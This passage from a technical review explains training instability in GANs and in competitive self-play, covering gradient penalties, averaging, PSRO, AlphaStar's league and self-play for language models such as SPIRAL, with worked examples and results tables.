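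$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The real part of each eigenvalue of this matrix gives the rate at which a small displacement grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Here the eigenvalues satisfy $\lambda^2 = -f'(0)^2$, so they are $\pm f'(0)\,i$, or $\pm 0.5i$ for the original objective. Both real parts are zero, so nothing pulls the players inwards.

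If the steps were infinitely small, $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ would stay constant and the players would follow an exact circle. With steps of finite size $h$, each update multiplies $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ by $1 + h^2 f'(\theta\psi)^2$, so the players spiral outward, as in the disc game. For $h = 0.1$, one full turn near the equilibrium takes about 126 steps and leaves the players 17 percent further from it.

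A *gradient penalty* charges the discriminator for having a steep slope. In the Dirac-GAN, Mescheder and colleagues subtract $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ from the discriminator's objective, so its update becomes

$$\psi_{k+1} = \psi_k + h\,\big(f'(\theta_k\psi_k)\,\theta_k - \gamma\psi_k\big).$$

This puts $-\gamma$ in the bottom right corner of the matrix. The eigenvalues now satisfy $\lambda^2 + \gamma\lambda + f'(0)^2 = 0$, which gives

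$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}.$$

For any positive $\gamma$, both eigenvalues have a negative real part, and sufficiently small steps lead to the equilibrium:

| Penalty $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Motion near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles |
| 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.4i | Spirals inwards |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | Moves inwards without rotating |
| 2 | −0.13 and −1.87 | Moves inwards without rotating, but more slowly |

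With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $h = 0.1$, one full turn reduces the distance to about 1 percent of what it was.

### Rotation in real GANs

The Dirac-GAN may be relevant to image generators even though they have millions of weights. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that, under certain assumptions, GANs converge near the equilibrium if the real and generated samples both spread smoothly over the whole space. But photographs probably occupy a thin sliver of all possible arrangements of pixels. Mescheder and colleagues argue that nothing in training then pushes the discriminator to flatten its slope in directions that lead away from the sliver, much as nothing drives $\psi$ to zero in their example.

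Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for rotation in GANs trained on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. For both GAN objectives they tested, they found eigenvalues with large imaginary parts, a sign of rotation. Most of the trained networks had still reached points that attract nearby settings of the weights, and their images scored well, so rotation doesn't always prevent training from settling.

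### Mode collapse and hopping

Real data often form clusters, or *modes*, such as the ten digits in a collection of handwritten numbers. In *mode collapse*, the generator produces only a few of them. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) argue in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that this happens because each update moves the generator towards its best response to a fixed discriminator, which is to put all its samples on the single point that looks most real to that discriminator.

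The discriminator then learns to reject that point. Other clusters now look more real to it, so the generator moves to one of them, and the discriminator learns to reject that one too. Metz and colleagues observed this with data arranged in eight clusters around a ring. A standard GAN put nearly all its samples on one cluster at a time and moved from cluster to cluster without ever covering them all at once.

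Their remedy, *unrolling*, simulates several discriminator updates before each generator update and takes into account how changing the generator would affect them. Moving all the generator's output to one cluster then brings less benefit, because the simulated discriminator soon learns to classify that output as fake. With ten simulated updates, the generator's output covered all eight clusters.

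Unrolling also helped with images that each combined three digits, where the 1,000 possible combinations count as modes. With a discriminator half the size of the generator, ten simulated updates raised the average number of modes generated from 628 to 817. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, they raised it from 31 to 327. But the program has to simulate these updates and differentiate through them every time it updates the generator, so training takes much more computation.

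### Why this is not a cycle of payoffs

As Metz and colleagues note, the hopping resembles rock-paper-scissors, in that each cluster works only until the opponent adapts. But a better learning rule achieves more in a GAN than in the disc game. With the ring of clusters, it leads to a generator that covers all eight, as the researchers wanted, whereas in the disc game it leads only to the centre, where an agent ties with everybody.

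The Dirac-GAN also has a best generator, the one with $\theta = 0$. If the discriminator's slope has an upper limit, a generator's worst-case result improves steadily as $\theta$ approaches 0, so generators can be ranked without cycles. Training circles the best generator because of rotation in the learning rule, not because of the payoffs.

### Games without an equilibrium

This explanation assumes that the game has an equilibrium. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) shows that some GANs don't have one, at least when each player must choose a single network rather than randomize among several.

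If the generator can reproduce the data exactly, an equilibrium exists in which the discriminator gives everything the same score. But training data are a finite set of examples, so such a generator would only have memorised them. In practice, researchers restrict the generator in ways that prevent this, so Farnia and Ozdaglar studied generators that cannot match the data.

In the simplest example, the data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation above 1, while the generator can produce only bell curves with a standard deviation of at most 1. The closest match is a curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Real samples still lie further from 0 on average than generated ones, so the best discriminator rates a sample as more likely to be real the further it lies from 0.

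But against this discriminator, the generator gains by moving its whole curve to one side. If the score is the distance from 0, shifting the centre to 3 raises the average score from 0.8 to 3.0. The discriminator would then learn to reject that side, so the pair cannot settle there either. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that no equilibrium exists in this example for several common GAN objectives, including the original one. In the opposite case, where the generator's curves are all too wide, they show that some GANs do have an equilibrium, because the discriminator scores the centre highest and the generator gains nothing by moving away from it.

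They also trained three types of practical GAN on handwritten digits and on photographs of celebrities for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. If the first stage had reached an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective in the second. In all six experiments, its objective improved rapidly while its images became much worse.

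The frozen discriminators were therefore easy to exploit, even though they had helped to train good generators. Berard and colleagues explain this by comparing a GAN to a ball on a saddle. The ball rolls off if the saddle stays still, but can stay in place if the saddle rotates fast enough. A GAN can likewise be stable because the discriminator reacts whenever the generator starts to drift. Most of the trained GANs they examined had settled at such points, where the generator could have improved its score if the discriminator had stopped learning. A GAN can apparently produce good images without reaching a Nash equilibrium.

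### What the remedies cost

*Separate learning rates* for the two players add almost no computation, though they take effort to tune. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) proves that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium if the two players learn at suitably different speeds. One of its assumptions is that the discriminator would converge to a best response if the generator were held fixed. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption, because a steeper slope is always better for the discriminator when $\theta$ is not 0. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate rates did not make the Dirac-GAN converge.

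Other remedies change the direction of each update. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, analysed several on the game $\min_\theta \max_\phi \theta\phi$, which is a Dirac-GAN with $f(t) = t$. An *extragradient* method takes a trial step, calculates the gradients there, and then applies them from the original position. The optimistic rule, which cured the circling in rock-paper-scissors, avoids the second calculation by reusing the previous gradient. Starting at distance 1 from the equilibrium, with steps of size 0.1, the methods give these results:

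| Method | Gradient calculations per step | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both players update at once | 1 | 145 |
| Players take turns | 1 | About 1 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.006 |
| Average of all positions, updating at once | 1 | 1.4 |
| Average of all positions, taking turns | 1 | 0.005 |

In *Training GANs with Optimism*, Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) proved that the optimistic rule converges in a family of such games, where each player's payoff is linear in its own parameters. The rule also improved their GANs for images and DNA sequences. For real networks, though, the guarantees are much weaker. Training normally estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. In *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*, Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues (2019) show that the resulting noise can stop standard methods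 from converging when they would converge with exact gradients. A more basic problem, which Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) identified in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, is that in some games a broad class of current methods can converge to regions that contain no solution, not even a local one.

*Averaging* changes which generator the researchers keep, without changing how the two networks train. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, computed a running average of the generator's weights that counted recent weights most. This needs memory for a second copy of the generator but hardly any extra computation, and it improved results on several image datasets.

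But the average still circles. In a simple game like the one in the table, Yazıcı and colleagues calculate that keeping 99.9 percent of the old average at each step shrinks the circle to about a thousandth of its size. Averaging all past weights equally can remove the circle entirely, but that average includes poor networks from early in training. If the players spiral outwards, as they do when both update at the same time, even the equal average moves away from the equilibrium.

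Yazıcı and colleagues also combined their running average with an optimistic method and with a gradient penalty, on data with 16 clusters. The averaging improved both, which suggests that neither had completely stopped the circling.

*Gradient penalties* change the game itself by penalizing the discriminator's slope. Mescheder and colleagues proved that applying this penalty at either real or generated samples makes a much wider class of GANs converge. The proof covers only training that starts near the equilibrium and assumes the generator can match the data. Researchers must also choose the penalty's strength, and each update takes more computation because the program must differentiate the slope as well as the score.

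Whether training converges also depends on the form of the penalty. The popular WGAN-GP penalty pushes the discriminator's slope towards a fixed positive value instead of 0. The discriminator therefore keeps pushing the generator even after the generator has matched the data, and training doesn't converge on the two-parameter Dirac-GAN. Researchers have still used WGAN-GP successfully on images, so failure to converge in this example doesn't rule out good results in practice.

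### A GAN without the tricks

By 2025, many researchers had moved on to *diffusion models*, which turn noise into an image by removing a little of it at a time. A standard diffusion model learns to undo noise that researchers added to real images. It has no opponent, so its training lacks this source of rotation.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argue that GANs had acquired an undeserved reputation for being hard to train. They combined penalties at both real and generated samples with a *relativistic* objective, in which the discriminator judges each generated sample in comparison with a real one. They tested the parts separately on 1,000 combinations of three digits:

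| Objective | Slope penalty | Modes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Real samples only | Training diverged |
| Relativistic | Real samples only | Training diverged |
| Original | Real and generated samples | 693 |
| Relativistic | Real and generated samples | 1,000 |

Both penalties were necessary for stability, although in theory either one is enough once training is close to the equilibrium. In the third row, training with the original objective was stable but the generator still missed 307 modes, so stability alone does not cure mode collapse. Huang and colleagues explain that a single boundary can separate all the real samples from all the generated ones, and the generator then only has to move its samples just past that boundary. Comparing samples in pairs removes this easy solution.

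The stable objective allowed Huang and colleagues to discard many of the tricks in StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, and to modernise its networks. They measured the results by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. On photographs of faces, their model scored 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On small images of 1,000 kinds of object, it scored 2.09 with one pass through the network, while EDM, a strong diffusion model, scored 2.23 with 79 passes. The GAN's images were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested it on large images of these objects or on generating images from text, the task for which diffusion models are best known.

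Developers also combine the two approaches. Many diffusion models operate on compressed images, and developers often train the compressor with a discriminator so that the restored images look sharp. A discriminator can also help a diffusion model take fewer, larger steps. In the comparisons by Huang and colleagues, one such hybrid, DDGAN, generated small photographs in 4 passes with an FID of 3.75, while an early diffusion model needed 1,000 passes to score 3.21. In these systems, adversarial training improves one part of a model that also learns from a fixed objective.

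### A contest with a fixed target

A GAN's two networks produce an autocurriculum, but the generator's goal is to match a fixed set of training data. Once it does, the discriminator can do no better than guess, neither network can improve, and the curriculum ends. Researchers can restart it with more varied data, but the new problems then come from the researchers rather than from the competition between the networks.

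The fixed target also makes progress easier to measure than in most competitive games. Researchers can count the modes a generator covers or compare its images with real ones, without relying on its current discriminator. On the ring of clusters, counting the clusters covered shows when a generator keeps fooling its latest discriminator without covering any more of the data.

Competition also doesn't have to leave both players more skilled. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to improve both the generator (the counterfeiters in their analogy) and the discriminator (the police), and during training it can. At the equilibrium, however, a discriminator that gives every possible image a probability of 1/2 of being real is a best response. Such a discriminator could not recognise even the crude fakes that the generator produced at the start.

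## Training methods that keep cycles from erasing progress

A game-playing agent, like a GAN's discriminator, can lose skills that its opponents no longer test. An obvious remedy is to keep training it against old opponents. Most methods for preventing cycles start from this idea and differ in which opponents they store and how often the learner plays each one. Some researchers now argue that stored opponents are often unnecessary because a small change to self-play can stop the cycles by itself.

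### Past champions and past averages

The hall of fame, which Rosin and Belew introduced in 1997, can contain only champions that the run has already produced. Simione and Nolfi suggest that this limitation sometimes made Nolfi and Floreano's robots do worse with a hall of fame than without one, because the robots adapted too closely to the few kinds of champion it stored.

In each round of *fictitious play*, a method from 1951, the learner finds a best response to an opponent who picks one of the learner's earlier policies uniformly at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock and switches moves when two are equally good plays rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and paper three times in its first 12 rounds.

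Each choice is still a single move that loses every game to its counter. But a player who picks at random from all 12 choices plays rock with probability 4/12, paper with 5/12 and scissors with 3/12, and the best reply to this mixture wins an average of only 1/12 of a point per game. In any two-player zero-sum game, the average of the policies approaches a Nash equilibrium, even if the latest policy keeps cycling. To play this average, a player has to store all the policies or train another network to imitate the average, as *neural fictitious self-play* does.

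Fictitious play can take a great deal of computation because it may need many rounds, and each one requires solving an entire reinforcement learning problem (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*).

### Policy-space response oracles

*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, also store every agent but concentrate on the ones that matter at equilibrium. In the version that Balduzzi and colleagues call "response to the Nash", each round has four steps:

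1. Play all the agents in the population against one another and record the results in a payoff matrix.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of that matrix, which is a mixture of agents that no member of the population can beat.
3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn from this mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the population and return to step 1. Stop if training finds no agent that beats the mixture.

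In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO finishes after adding two agents:

| Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | +1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | +1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None beats it | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO makes the same choices as self-play in the first two rounds. Self-play would then return to rock, whereas PSRO has all three moves and mixes them. Until PSRO adds scissors, an opponent can beat its mixture in every game, so exploitability stays at its maximum. In a transitive game, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the best agent, so PSRO reduces to self-play.

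Any agent that beats the equilibrium mixture must be new, because no existing member can beat it. In a finite game, PSRO with exact best responses must therefore stop eventually, and it can stop only at an equilibrium of the whole game. This may take a very long time in a game with many policies, and computing the payoff matrix also takes much more work as the population grows. A population of 900 agents has 404,550 pairings, and each may need many games.

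### Why a larger gamescape counts as progress

If a game has no best agent, a training method needs some other quantity to increase. Balduzzi and colleagues propose enlarging the *gamescape*, the set of all results that a population can achieve by mixing its members.

Rock scores (0, −1, 1) against rock, paper and scissors, and paper scores (1, 0, −1). A player who uses each half the time gets the average, (0.5, −0.5, 0). Plotted on a graph, rock alone is a point, and mixtures of rock and paper form a line segment. Adding scissors turns the segment into a triangle that contains (0, 0, 0), the results of equilibrium play. A second copy of scissors would not enlarge the triangle. In practice, researchers know only the results among agents they have already trained, so they work with the shape formed from those results, called the *empirical gamescape*.

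If one population's gamescape contains another's, the first population can reproduce any result the second can achieve, so it does at least as well against any third population. This makes gamescapes useful for measuring progress, because the gamescape of a population that keeps its old agents cannot shrink. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding an agent that beats the equilibrium mixture always enlarges the gamescape.

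But an agent that loses to everybody in a new way can enlarge it too. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore define a second measure, *effective diversity*, which counts only the agents in the equilibrium mixture:

$$d(P) = \sum_{i,j \in P} p_i\,p_j\,\max(\phi(i,j),\,0),$$

where $p_i$ is agent $i$'s equilibrium probability and $\phi(i,j)$ is its result against agent $j$. Rock and paper alone have an effective diversity of 0, because paper beats rock and takes all the probability. With all three moves it is 1/3. In the disc game, the inner ring of three agents scores 0.29 and the outer ring 1.15, because the outer ring's members beat one another by larger margins.

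### Training agents against those they already beat

PSRO would never find the outer ring if it started with the inner one. The inner ring's equilibrium mixture already ties with every agent in the disc, so no new agent can beat it and training stops. Balduzzi and colleagues identify the method's failure mode as finding an equilibrium while leaving most of the game unexplored.

Their alternative, *rectified Nash response*, changes step 3. Each agent in the equilibrium mixture trains separately, against only the members of the mixture that it beats or ties. Rock, for example, gets better at beating scissors but doesn't train against paper.

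The disc game shows the reason for ignoring weaknesses. In a ring of three where A beats B and C beats A, training A against B pushes A within 30 degrees of straight outwards, while training it against C pushes it mostly towards the centre. The triangle formed by the three agents therefore grows if they all work on their strengths, but shrinks if they all work on their weaknesses, which makes them more alike.

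Balduzzi and colleagues compared the methods on two games. One was a small version of Blotto, in which players divided 10 coins among three areas. The other was *differentiable Lotto*, in which each player placed servers on a square to attract nine customers, who mostly went to the nearest servers. Populations from rectified Nash response outperformed those from the other methods in both games over a wide range of training budgets. Ordinary PSRO and a form of fictitious play did about equally well, and the final agent from self-play did worst. In Lotto, all the methods enlarged the gamescape, but only rectified Nash response did so in every round.

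These budgets counted training steps but not the games needed to fill in the payoff matrix. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that those games took little compute for populations of this size, but the extra compute would matter more in a league of hundreds of agents.

If every agent has its own peculiar weakness, rectified Nash response can keep producing specialists that each exploit one opponent and are useless against the rest. It can also miss an agent that beats everybody. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat each of the others by 0.3 on average. Ordinary PSRO would find it in the next round, because it earns 0.3 against an equal mixture of the old moves, while each of them earns 0. Under the rectified rule, rock trains only against rock and scissors. Rock already averages 0.5 against those two, so the fourth move looks worse at 0.3. The same is true for paper and scissors,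 so the population never finds the fourth move.

### AlphaStar's league

The largest test of stored opponents was AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a *league* of agents with different jobs. All of them started from networks that had learned to imitate 971,000 human games. The league then trained 12 agents, four for each of the game's three races:

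| Type | Opponents | What happens after a frozen copy joins the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | Current main agents in 35% of games, all past players in 50%, and players it has forgotten how to beat or past main exploiters in 15% | It continues training |
| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, or sometimes earlier ones if it wins less than 20% of its games | It restarts from the imitation network |
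| League exploiter (6) | All past players | It restarts with a probability of 25% |

The main agents are meant to play against people. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. An exploiter doesn't need to be good in general. A copy of it joins the league once the exploiter beats its targets in more than 70 percent of games or reaches a time limit. The main agents then have to learn to beat that copy.

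Vinyals and colleagues also changed how agents choose among past players. Fictitious play chooses them all equally often, which wastes games on opponents that the learner almost always beats. *Prioritised fictitious self-play* instead chooses each opponent with a probability proportional to $f(x)$, where $x$ is the learner's win rate against it. Main agents normally use $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of similar strength. With three opponents and $p = 2$, the choices would be:

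| Learner's win rate | Equal choice | Hardest first | Similar strength first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

To find out which parts mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments with one race on one map. They compared ways of choosing opponents for main agents, without exploiters. Their measure of forgetting was an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

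| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents learned faster through self-play than through fictitious play, but they also forgot more. Combining the two methods gained only 21 Elo points over self-play, though ratings alone may understate the value of training against past opponents. Exploiters had a larger effect on ratings. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. With these additions, the whole league's performance at equilibrium against other leagues rose from 6 percent to 35 percent and then to 62 percent.

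Human data mattered far more than any of this. Without it, the agent scored only 149. On the same scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the easiest built-in opponent scores 418. To explain why, Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that fights well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it uses them badly at first and loses, so it goes back to ground units. The league can preserve a strategy that some agent has learned, but it may never produce one that takes thousands of correct steps to pay off.

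The full league ran for 44 days and used 32 of Google's specialised chips for each of its 12 agents. Nine of the 12 agents were exploiters, so three quarters of the chips trained agents that nobody planned to deploy. The final main agents ranked above 99.8 percent of human players.

Among the league's players for one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million three-way cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and the equilibrium over all players gave most of its weight to recent ones. The league's many cycles therefore did not stop its main agents from progressing. But AlphaStar played people under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not study it over many games to find weaknesses.

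Later projects tried to run leagues with fewer resources or make them more thorough. *TStarBot-X* (2020) used a similar league that generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave each exploiter a particular goal, which made exploiters much better at finding weaknesses.

### Discarding gains that don't generalise

Simione and Nolfi's method for predator and prey robots borrows a standard idea from machine learning, which is to hold back some data for testing. There were 80 robots on each side, and each phase worked as follows:

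1. Choose 10 opponents that differ in which robots can beat them, and 10 robots that do well against them.
2. Evolve copies of these robots against the 10 opponents for 100 generations.
3. Test the original and evolved robots against all 80 opponents, and keep the best 80 robots.

Step 3 is likely to eliminate a robot that has learned a trick against the 10 training opponents but become worse against the other 70. For comparison, Simione and Nolfi ran an algorithm that always evaluated robots against all the current opponents. Each version had five runs of 150,000 generations.

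With the plain algorithm, robots kept improving against their current opponents, but the researchers found no evidence of lasting progress. Later robots did not do significantly better against old opponents than against current ones, nor did they do significantly better than their ancestors against final-generation opponents. With the filter, predators from the last generation scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 but only 0.25 against prey from their own generation, so the prey had become much harder to catch. Against final-generation opponents, predators improved significantly until about generation 80,000 and prey until about 120,000. The filter therefore delayed stagnation for a long time but may not have prevented it.

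*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compared this method, now called Generalist, with three that use archives. *Archive* is a plain hall of fame. *Maxsolve\** limits the archive to 25,000 opponents and removes those that another member consistently outperforms. *Archive\** has ten populations that fill one shared archive, to make the opponents more varied. Each method had ten runs with the same budget of 75 billion simulation steps. The best robots from every run then played the best opponents from all 40 runs:

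| Method | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The results support the abstract's claim that all four methods produced global progress in the long run, although the abstract also describes Generalist as the only method that did. In all four, later robots generally did better than earlier ones, even against opponents from the future, but only Generalist improved in every phase. Its advantage over each of the others was statistically significant. Archive\* also beat Archive, but its lead over Maxsolve\* could be due to chance.

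The plain hall of fame's success contrasts with Nolfi and Floreano's mixed results. The learning algorithm may explain part of this success, because it carried some momentum from earlier updates, which the researchers expected to help robots remain effective against earlier opponents. The comparison also had no group without stored or held-back opponents, so it can't show how much the archives contributed.

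Even the best method left strange weaknesses. One Generalist predator could catch a wide range of prey, but it spun on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it.

### Self-play without a population

The alternative to storing opponents is to change the learning rule. *Magnetic mirror descent*, which Rudolph and colleagues took as their starting point, chooses each new policy by

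$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}[q(A)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

The first term rewards actions with a high value $q(A)$ against the current opponent, which in self-play is a copy of the learner. KL measures how much two policies differ. The second term, called *regularisation*, pulls the policy towards a fixed reference $\rho$, often one that chooses all actions with equal probability, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull. The third term keeps the new policy close to the previous one, and a larger $\eta$ allows bigger updates.

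In rock-paper-scissors, with equal probabilities as the reference, a small deviation from equilibrium changes in size at each update by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2/3}}{1+\alpha\eta}.$$

The numerator comes from circling and always exceeds 1. The denominator comes from the pull towards the reference. Whether the learner spirals inwards depends on both settings:

| Regularisation $\alpha$ | Update size $\eta$ | Change in distance per update |
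|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Grows by 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Shrinks by 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 1 | Grows by 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Grows by 0.07% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Shrinks by 0.008% |

Regularisation pulls the policy inward, as a gradient penalty does in a GAN. But in most games the equilibrium isn't an equal mixture, so a strong pull leaves the policy away from the equilibrium. The learner therefore has to reduce $\alpha$ over time, and the table shows that it must then also make smaller updates.

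Stratego is a hard test for this approach. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways, so players have to bluff and vary their strategies. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) used a related form of regularisation to approach an equilibrium instead of circling it. It trained without a league and, according to Zhang and colleagues, ranked third among players on the Gravon games platform.

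*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) went further with a program called Ataraxos. Its training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then gradually reduces both together. During play, Ataraxos also searches ahead, using a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas Sokota and colleagues estimate that computing for earlier industrial efforts cost millions.

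Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that would not adapt, and earned an extra 100 dollars for every win. This tested exploitability better than AlphaStar's anonymous games did. But the match lasted only 20 games, while the adversaries that beat KataGo learned by playing against it for much longer than a person could.

### Whether populations are needed

Rudolph and colleagues tested the issue more directly, in five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Four were versions of tic-tac-toe or three-by-three Hex in which players can't see each other's moves, and the fifth was a dice game of bluffing. The researchers compared seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs, which took over 345,000 hours of processor time. Three of the algorithms were *policy gradient* methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. These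 included magnetic mirror descent and PPO, a standard algorithm that researchers had often dismissed for such games.

None of the other four algorithms outperformed these three, though neural fictitious self-play occasionally came close. PSRO did poorly in most of the games, but some of its runs found an exact equilibrium in one. DeepNash's algorithm also usually did worse than the three, so regularisation alone does not ensure a good result. Rudolph and colleagues think PPO had failed in earlier comparisons partly because researchers copied settings from single-agent problems and so used too little regularisation.

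They caution that four of the games are similar and that they tested only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of variants. Every run stopped after 10 million steps, although early tests suggested that all the algorithms were still improving at that point. This limit probably hurts PSRO most, because PSRO has to divide its steps among many separate best responses.

A larger game gives similar evidence. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online war game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The agent trained only against its current self, using PPO and a bonus for keeping its choices random. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Against people, the researchers used a running average of the network's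 weights, which was consistently stronger than the latest version.

These results show that games with hidden information don't always require a population, but they don't show that AlphaStar's league was useless. AlphaStar already had a penalty of the same form as the second term in magnetic mirror descent, with a policy that imitated human play as the reference. Adding that penalty raised its rating from 1,020 to 1,400 in the smaller experiments, and exploiters later added another 284 points to an agent that had it. However, the penalty pulled the agent towards human play, and nobody has compared a full StarCraft league with self-play tuned as in Ataraxos on the same budget.

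### What each method guarantees

The formal guarantees apply to two-player zero-sum games, and the methods aim at different things:

| Method | Approach to equilibrium | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | Not guaranteed | Whatever past champions provide |
| Fictitious play | Guaranteed for the average policy | Not a goal |
| PSRO | Guaranteed for the population's equilibrium mixture | Grows with each successful round, but may stop at equilibrium |
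| Rectified Nash response | Not guaranteed | The direct goal |
| AlphaStar's league | Not guaranteed | Encouraged by exploiters and restarts |
| Generalist | Not a goal, since it seeks a high average score | Encouraged by varied training opponents |
| Regularised self-play | Proved for some versions | Randomness within a single policy |

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that one policy gradient method for regularised self-play approaches an equilibrium of the regularised game. The proof applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last one. An equilibrium of the regularised game can also differ from that of the original game.

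The guarantees for fictitious play and PSRO assume exact best responses, but training a neural network can't be relied on to find these in a large game. If training fails to find a strategy that beats the current mixture, PSRO stops as if that mixture were unbeatable. A population of Go programs that all misjudged rings of stones could stop improving while still losing to the attack that beat KataGo.

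These methods control which opponents a learner faces or how much its policy changes at each update, but none guarantees new skills, because the learner still has to find a better policy by trial and error. In the Generals.io project, untrained agents almost never captured the enemy base by chance, so they had too few wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore placed the bases a few steps apart at first and moved them further apart as the agent improved. AlphaStar depended on human games for the same reason.

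## Self-play in language models

Language models start self-play with an advantage like the one AlphaStar got from human games. They first learn to predict an enormous amount of human text, in a stage called *pretraining*, so their first attempts at a game or a maths problem are seldom random. This makes self-play easier to start, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because a higher score after self-play may come from knowledge the model already had.

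Self-play with language models takes two main forms. In one, copies of a model play a zero-sum game against each other, as AlphaZero did. In the other, a *proposer* sets problems, a *solver* answers them, and a *verifier* decides whether the answers are right. The same network often serves as both proposer and solver, with different instructions for each role.

### Copies of a model playing games

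In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Each model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The only reward came at the end of each game, and training lasted 400 steps on eight GPUs. They then tested the models on eight reasoning benchmarks, six of them mainly mathematical, although none of the games taught school mathematics.

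| Starting model | Average score before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The imitation column shows a control in which the models copied 25,000 games played by a larger model. Self-play gave a higher average in every case. Training on just one of the three games, Kuhn poker, was enough for most of the gain, taking Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4.

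Another control replaced the learning opponent with a fixed one. Training against an opponent that moved at random collapsed. Training against a fixed version of Gemini raised the model's win rate from 0 to 62.5 percent, but its reasoning scores soon levelled off. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model was exploiting Gemini's weaknesses, and that self-play's advantage comes from an opponent that keeps adapting. This is closer to a clean test of competition than most of the earlier experiments with simulated bodies, but Gemini also plays differently from the model being trained, so a frozen copy of that model would have been a better control.

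The self-play model won between 50.9 and 52.3 percent of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that self-play provided a steady challenge. But a model that cycled through the same strategies, or hardly changed, could produce the same win rates, so the benchmark scores are much better evidence of progress.

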